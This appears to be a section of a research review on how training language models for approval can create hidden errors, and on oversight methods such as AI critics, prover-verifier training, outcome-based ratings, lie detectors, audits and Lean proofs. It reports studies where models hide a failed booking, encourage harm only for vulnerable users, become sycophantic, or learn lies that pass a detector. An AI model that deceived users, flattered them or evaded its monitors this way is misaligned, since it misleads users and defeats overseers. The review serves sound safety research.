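In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) used models instead of people as judges. GPT-4o-mini played 20 people with different biographies, who compared pairs of sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts. Two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, then learned from the messages that most of this audience preferred. In a second version of the training, the two models also learned to predict the audience's comments.

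The models wrote their messages from product descriptions, candidates' biographies or news articles. The simulated audience did not see these sources, so it had no direct way to detect an invented detail. For example, one trained model wrote that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description did not mention. GPT-4o compared the messages with their sources to find such claims.

The headline result is a 188.6% rise in disinformation in Qwen's social media posts, from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from about 17 to 49 posts in 1,024. This change is too large to dismiss as chance, but some of the other increases are much weaker. Misrepresentation in Qwen's sales pitches rose by 57.1%, but that is an increase from about 9 pitches to 15, and the audience did not clearly prefer the new pitches to the old ones.

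Disinformation in Llama's campaign messages rose from 5.08% to 6.41%, but in its social media posts it fell from 7.78% to 5.53%, even though the audience preferred the new posts. El and Zou also repeated the training with an audience defined by age, income and similar characteristics instead of biographies. On average, election disinformation did not change, and social media disinformation fell in three of the four training runs. Misrepresentation in sales pitches still rose in all four runs.

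El and Zou then asked people to compare Llama's sales pitches from before and after training. Participants preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), so the appeal it had learned from simulated customers carried over to real people. False claims can explain little of this, because Llama's misrepresentation rate had risen only from 2.28% to 2.60%. Participants chose which product they would rather buy and did not look for errors, so the experiment cannot distinguish hidden errors from visible ones.

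### Feedback from users

Paid raters usually compare several answers to the same prompt and follow written instructions. Users typically see one answer to their own question and may rate it thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or not rate it at all. They know what they wanted, whereas InstructGPT's labellers had to guess. But people often ask a question because they don't know the answer, and they may rate the answer before finding out whether the advice worked. They also have no instructions to put accuracy above reassurance.

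User feedback appeals to companies because it is free and they can keep collecting it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied the risks of optimizing for it by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task, a user asked the model to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error the user could not see. Users tended to give negative feedback when the model mentioned the error.

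The booking tool did not work, so the model could not fix the error, and hiding it was the easiest way to get approval. After training, the model claimed that the booking had succeeded, discouraged the user from making the trip, or asked for more details as though nothing had gone wrong. Training had turned a visible error into a hidden one. A real user would eventually discover the missing ticket, but perhaps only after giving a positive rating.

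In another task, users asked for support with problems such as drug use. When only 2% of users rewarded the model for encouraging harmful behaviour, it learned to recognise those users and encourage them, while treating the other 98% normally. It often scored no worse than before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. A developer who looked only at those tests or at typical conversations could easily miss the change.

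These results show what such training can produce, but they don't establish how common it would be with real users. Williams and colleagues gave the vulnerable users backgrounds suggesting they were gullible or dependent, which made it unusually clear to the model who was vulnerable. They also chose tasks where they expected problems.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model much more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Among other changes, the update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users.

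OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It thinks user ratings probably amplified the shift because they can favour agreeable answers. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". But OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not report a test that removed only the user ratings, so their share of the effect is unknown.

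Several checks missed the problem. The model generally did well on automated tests of its abilities and behaviour, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Safety tests focused on malicious use, and none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI released it because the user results were positive. The user trial was a poor test for sycophancy because it relied on the same kind of approval that had helped cause it.

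OpenAI completed the release on Friday, April 25, and by Sunday its monitoring of usage and user feedback had made it clear that something was wrong. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began to restore the previous version on Monday. A pattern of flattery is easier to notice across many conversations than in a single reply, which may seem fine to the person who receives it.

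The case shows that optimising for approval can produce a fault that a company's tests and trial users miss. The company published no figures on factual accuracy before and after the update, so it is unclear whether the model made more factual errors or whether people caught fewer of them.

### Which kinds of error changed

Showing that hidden errors increased requires evidence that the model made more errors that its judges missed. The studies differ in how close they come to providing this evidence.

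| Study | Who judged | What changed | Type of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosking and colleagues | People | Confident wording reduced the share of errors caught | More hidden errors, but from prompts, not training |
| Zhou, Hwang and colleagues | People and a reward model | RLHF models hedged less | Cannot tell, because errors were not compared |
| Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues | People | Fewer refusals, more right and wrong answers | Fewer visible failures, and some errors missed by people |
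| Hackenburg and colleagues | A reward model trained on people's responses | Selection slightly increased false claims | Cannot tell how many people noticed |
| El and Zou | Simulated people | False claims rose in some tasks and fell in others | Cannot tell how many people would notice |
| Williams and colleagues | Simulated users | The model concealed failed bookings | More hidden errors |
| OpenAI | Users and a main reward signal | More sycophantic replies | Cannot tell |

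The clearest evidence that hidden errors rise after training comes from simulated users and a task that the model could not complete. InstructGPT's drop in made-up information is the clearest example of visible errors falling, but it counts only what the raters caught.

### Errors in current models

Even when a current model's reply disputes a false statement, readers may not recognise the disagreement. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) showed crowdworkers models' replies to false statements and measured whether they then rated the statements as less accurate. The replies included indirect corrections and mixtures of disagreement and affirmation, and most forms of disagreement did not reliably lower the ratings. The study did not test whether training for approval had made the replies less direct.

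Knowing that AI makes mistakes is not enough to find them. In a May 2025 survey reported in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), most respondents believed that generative AI at least sometimes gets facts wrong or makes things up. That belief could make people more suspicious of every answer, which would raise both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate without improving d′.

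Errors from stronger models may also be harder to find, at least for other models. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) asked AI models to identify wrong programs that had passed a weak set of tests. They did well on programs from a model with 1.5 billion parameters. But when two leading models read wrong programs of the kind they produced themselves, they scored only 0.592 to 0.639, above chance but weak. GPT-5.6 did better on these programs, but still far worse than any of the readers did on the small model's programs.

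This fits the idea that capable models leave fewer obvious mistakes. But the programs came from different models, not from one model before and after training, so greater ability could explain the result without any selection for approval. The readers were also AI models, and people who could run their own tests on the programs might catch errors that a reader would miss.

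## Oversight methods that keep errors detectable

Researchers have tried several ways to stop hidden errors from surviving selection. Some methods help raters catch these errors, and one trains models to write solutions that are easier to check. Audits and computer-checked proofs test outputs without relying on raters' impressions.

### AI critics

An AI critic is a language model that points out faults in another model's answer, which gives a rater cues they might have missed. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a critic that OpenAI trained using RLHF on a model from the GPT-4 family.

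Training a critic this way could repeat the original problem, because people might reward criticism that merely sounds convincing. To prevent this, contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and recorded them. When they ranked several critiques of a program, they knew of at least one real fault that a good critique should mention. Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse in automated tests.

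CriticGPT caught many more planted bugs than human reviewers did, although the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent about 50 minutes on each program. For mistakes ChatGPT had made on its own, contractors preferred the AI critiques to human ones 63% of the time. However, a rater had already noticed those mistakes, so this result provides little evidence about hidden errors.

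A better test used ChatGPT training data, most of it not code, that a first rater had called flawless. When CriticGPT reported a problem with an answer, a second rater saw its critique, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the problem was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Without critiques, second raters gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of the "flawless" answers. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had criticised. If it criticised a quarter of all the answers, for example, it would have exposed problems in 6% of them, the same share that second raters found unaided, but the raters would have had to read only a quarter as many answers.

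Critics sometimes invent faults. If invented faults make raters reject correct answers as often as real faults make them reject answers with hidden errors, selection doesn't change the ratio of correct answers to answers with hidden errors. McAleese and colleagues argue that people can filter the criticism. When contractors edited CriticGPT's critiques, they often deleted comments. The edited critiques were more complete than critiques people wrote alone and contained fewer invented faults than CriticGPT's own.

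A critic's effect on selection, like that of a rater's own mistakes, depends on whether the critic misses the same errors every time. The earlier three-type example had one hidden error for every ten correct outputs, and both passed 90% of the time. Suppose a critic halves the pass rate of hidden errors without affecting correct outputs. If each hidden error has a fresh chance of being caught in every round, four rounds leave one for every 160 correct outputs. If the critic always catches the same half and misses the rest, one remains for every 20, however many rounds follow.

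Later results suggest that blind spots are a serious problem. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, two leading models did only slightly better than chance at spotting wrong programs of the kind they produced themselves, though neither was specifically trained as a critic. McAleese and colleagues expect critics to keep improving while human ability stays the same, but the models that critics check are improving too. The team never trained a model on ratings made with a critic's help, so the experiment does not show how many errors would remain after selection.

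### Training for solutions that people can check

Rewarding a model only for being right can make its errors harder to find. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model on school mathematics problems, rewarding it for correct final answers but not for convincing anyone. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions became longer and eventually almost unintelligible. Contractors given 45 seconds per solution could reliably tell the starting model's correct solutions from its incorrect ones, but they became slower and less accurate as training went on, especially on problems the model could not reliably solve.

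To keep solutions readable, Kirchner and colleagues trained two models against each other. A large model, the prover, wrote solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, scored how likely they were to be correct. Each round had two stages:

1. The verifier learned to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using equal numbers of both from earlier versions of the prover.
2. The prover learned to play two roles. In the "helpful" role, it earned rewards for correct solutions that the verifier found convincing. In the "sneaky" role, it earned them for incorrect solutions that the verifier found convincing.

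The sneaky solutions then went into the verifier's training data for the next round. The method deliberately produces hidden errors so that the verifier can learn to recognise them before they spread.

Over successive rounds, contractors judged the helpful solutions more accurately and quickly. By the end, they judged them about as well as the starting model's solutions, even though the trained model solved substantially more problems. Their accuracy on sneaky solutions fell, which means that errors designed to fool a small model also became harder for people to notice. The result for sneaky solutions comes from a pilot study that the researchers describe as potentially flawed.

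A rise in raters' accuracy is weaker evidence of better judgement than a rise in d′, because raters who tend to approve solutions will be right more often when more solutions are correct. But this tendency cannot easily explain the whole result, because the model trained only for correctness solved even more problems, and raters became worse at judging its work.

The helpful prover solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correctness, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". They suggest that developers might avoid it by letting one model reason in whatever way works best and training another to turn the result into a readable solution, but they have not tested this.

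The method also needs an answer key, and a developer who has one could simply use it to reject wrong answers. The researchers hope that a model trained on problems with known answers will also write checkable solutions when the answers are unknown. They trained on only one set of fairly easy problems, so they could not test this either.

In another version, the prover's only reward was the verifier's score, as in ordinary RLHF. The verifier still learned from the answer key and generally became harder to fool, but contractors' accuracy did not change significantly from round to round. This test had the same design flaws as the pilot study, so it is only weak evidence that solutions stay readable to people when the prover's own reward depends on correctness.

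Training worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. Training became unstable with a verifier ten times smaller than that range, and a verifier as large as the prover stopped getting harder to fool.

### Rating advice after its consequences

A rater who judges advice immediately has to guess how it will turn out, and the advice itself can influence that guess. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this in *RLHS* with a shopping assistant. The assistant could see a table of three products' features, but the customer had to ask about them. In one example, a customer needed a television with 8K resolution, and none of the three had it. A model trained on immediate ratings said two of them did.

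Liang and colleagues propose showing raters a simulated outcome before they rate the assistant. A simulated customer talks to the assistant, decides whether to buy, learns whether the product meets the requirement and only then rates the service. The outcome doesn't depend on what the assistant said, so a false claim about the product cannot change it. They argue that this removes the incentive to mislead even if the simulation is sometimes inaccurate.

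The researchers used a large language model as the customer during training, then tested two versions of Llama 3 on 200 people. Half used a version trained on immediate ratings, and half used one trained on ratings given after the outcome. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5 before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. True utility was −1 for an unsuitable purchase and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable purchase, it was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

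| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before the outcome, participants were about equally satisfied with the assistant trained on immediate ratings and the one trained on outcomes, although the first gave much worse advice. Their immediate ratings correlated significantly with true utility only for the assistant trained on outcomes. Training on outcomes therefore improved the advice and made people's first impressions more informative.

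The main difficulty is that many consequences are hard to simulate. It is easy to check whether a product has 8K resolution, but it may take years to find out whether career advice was right. Liang and colleagues accept that complicated situations would need simulations that adapt as events unfold. They also report that the model trained on shopping outcomes did better on general tests of truthfulness. Its average score on one set of tests for made-up information was 0.50, compared with 0.44 for the original model and 0.43 for the one trained on immediate ratings.

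Removing the incentive to mislead doesn't correct a model's honest mistakes. If a model wrongly believes that a treatment works and also simulates the patient's outcome, the simulated patient will recover. Feedback from outcomes can also be one-sided. In the human study, people who didn't buy a product received no further information, so they could not discover that the assistant had talked them out of a suitable one.

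### Lie detectors in preference labelling

Software can sometimes detect a lie from a model's internal activations even when a rater can't detect it from the wording. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested what happens when developers use such a detector to help label training data. They built a dataset of about 65,000 questions, each with background information, a truthful answer and a deceptive answer that contradicted the background. They trained a detector on 5% of the examples, then used it to label the rest.

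A formula generated the labels, imitating raters who prefer a lie to the truth unless the detector flags it. It scored an undetected lie 2, the truth 1 and a detected lie −1. Converted into preferences, these scores mean that a rater would choose an undetected lie over the truth 73% of the time and a detected lie over the truth about 12% of the time, though the paper gives the second figure as 5%.

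The researchers trained models on these labels in two ways. In GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, the model writes several answers to each question and learns from the ones that a reward model scores highest. In DPO, the model learns directly from existing pairs of answers instead of writing its own during training. The table gives results for three of the trained models, each tested on 100 questions.

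| Method | Lies the detector caught during labelling | Answers that were lies after training |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, a detector that caught more than about 90% of lies generally produced honest models. When it caught less than about 70%, most answers were lies, and nearly all of those lies passed the detector used in training. Between those rates, the outcome depended on the penalty for moving away from the honest starting model. With a detector that caught roughly 70% of lies, a strong penalty reduced lying almost to zero, while with a weak one (β below 0.05) about 90% of answers were undetected lies. DPO kept lies below 25% with realistic detectors, and the penalty made little difference.

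The scores show how much GRPO models adapted to the detector. A lie scores 2 if it passes and −1 if it is caught, while telling the truth scores 1. If a detector catches a share p of lies, a model that lies without regard to the detector averages 2(1 − p) − p = 2 − 3p, which is less than 1 when p is above one third. A detector that catches 57% of lies should therefore make lying score worse than telling the truth. But the model trained with it lied 93% of the time, so it must have learned to favour lies that passed. A detector can therefore be much less safe after training than its earlier catch rate suggests.

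Critics of this approach argue that developers should never train against a monitor, because this rewards models for evading it. Cundy and Gleave agree that lying undetected remains the highest-scoring behaviour in their setup. They reply that training doesn't always lead to that behaviour, and that companies are likely to use detectors anyway because careful human labelling is expensive. They recommend detectors that catch over 90% of lies, methods like DPO, a strong penalty and a separate monitor that isn't used for labelling.

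They are unsure whether these conditions would be enough for larger models. Detectors tend to work better on larger models, but those models may also need fewer examples to learn which lies go undetected. The largest model in the experiment had 8 billion parameters, and its lies plainly contradicted text it had just been given. A detector trained on such lies may not detect when a model is mistaken rather than lying.

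### Audits kept out of training

An audit is a thorough check of a random sample of outputs, and developers can keep its results out of training. Auditors need an advantage over the raters, such as more time or access to the original sources. Otherwise, they will approve the same hidden errors.

Suppose auditors check 300 randomly chosen outputs and find no errors. If the model's true error rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is 4.9% when p is 1%. A model with an error rate of 1% or more would therefore pass less than 5% of the time, so the auditors can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. In general, if n randomly chosen outputs are all correct, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is roughly 3/n.

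| Outputs checked | Errors found | Error rate is below (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |

The first row matters when errors are concentrated in one kind of task. If only 30 of the 300 outputs answer hard questions, finding no errors is consistent with an error rate of up to 9.5% on hard questions. The limits also assume that auditors notice every error. If they notice 80%, the 1% limit becomes about 1.25%. The audit sets no limit on any kind of error they never notice.

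Checking takes modest effort compared with training. McAleese and colleagues' contractors spent 50 minutes on each code review. At that rate, checking 300 outputs would take 250 hours.

The guarantee weakens if developers keep revising the model until it passes. Suppose every version has an error rate of 1%, and the auditors check a fresh sample of 300 outputs each time. Each version has a 4.9% chance of passing by luck, so the chance that at least one of 20 versions passes is 63%. To be 95% confident despite 20 attempts, auditors must allow each version only a 0.25% chance of passing by luck. With 300 clean outputs, they can claim only that the error rate is below 2%. To claim that it is below 1%, they would have to require about 600 clean outputs from each version.

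Reusing the same questions is much worse. A model with a 5% error rate would get about 15 of the 300 wrong. If the developers correct only those 15 answers, the model passes the next audit but still gets 5% of all other questions wrong. The 300 questions are no longer a random sample of the model's work, so the calculation no longer applies.

Using an audit to decide which version to release is also a form of selection, so no audit that affects anything is completely separate from selection, but the effect is weak. Choosing one of 20 versions is a case of best-of-n, so it can make a rare fault at most 20 times as common, whereas training on the auditors' individual verdicts has no such limit. Using an audit to decide whether to release a model is therefore much less risky than using it to teach the model what auditors approve.

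### Computer-checked proofs

Mathematicians can now have a computer check every step of a proof instead of relying on a reader's impression. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean is the most popular program for this among mathematicians. Its creator, de Moura (2026), explains in *Lean* that users have to trust only a small part of the program, and that other programs can check the same proofs independently.

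On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, reporting solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but these three did not, as Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) points out.

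That pattern alone is weak evidence. All three withdrawals came from a single mistake, and more than half the manuscripts had no code, so the mistake could easily have fallen among those by chance. The better argument for Lean is that a proof depending on a wrong sign fails at the step where the sign matters, however well written it is.

Checking proofs in Lean is particularly useful when a model makes many attempts. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. Suppose a model finds correct proofs for 300 of 4,000 problems and convincing but wrong ones for another 100. Readers who cannot tell them apart would accept all 400, a quarter of them wrong. Lean would accept only the 300, and further attempts could add correct proofs without adding wrong ones. By contrast,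 OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* says that, for a separate set of problems, the company sometimes presented the best of several attempts, "selected by human judgment".

The amount of work formal proof required used to be a strong objection to it. Hales recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years. In 2026, Anthropic's AI produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can use to check their own papers. But faster proofs do not help with claims that nobody can state formally, which include most of the advice, summaries and essays that raters judge in RLHF.

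People still have to check that the formal statement matches what they meant. Xena illustrates this with a version of Fermat's Last Theorem, the theorem that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. The Lean version looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody could prove it, and that failure would alert people to the mistake. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous, because the proof will pass. For example, a theorem that accidentally requires n to be both above 3 and below 3 is automatically true, because no such n exists.

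A correct proof can also be attached to the wrong claim. Xena counted 290 theorems in OpenAI's release that came with Lean code, and for about 38 of them the code did not state the paper's main result. One manuscript claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an open problem since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed that the code covered the main theorem, but a reader who saw that the paper came with code could easily assume it did.

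Checking a theorem's statement usually takes much less work than checking its proof, but it can still take a lot. The company Axiom used AI to produce a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The file containing the statement draws on more than 250,000 lines of AI-generated code, about 5,600 of which contain the definitions that give the theorem its meaning. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions carefully. The best evidence that they are right is that the proof works, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.
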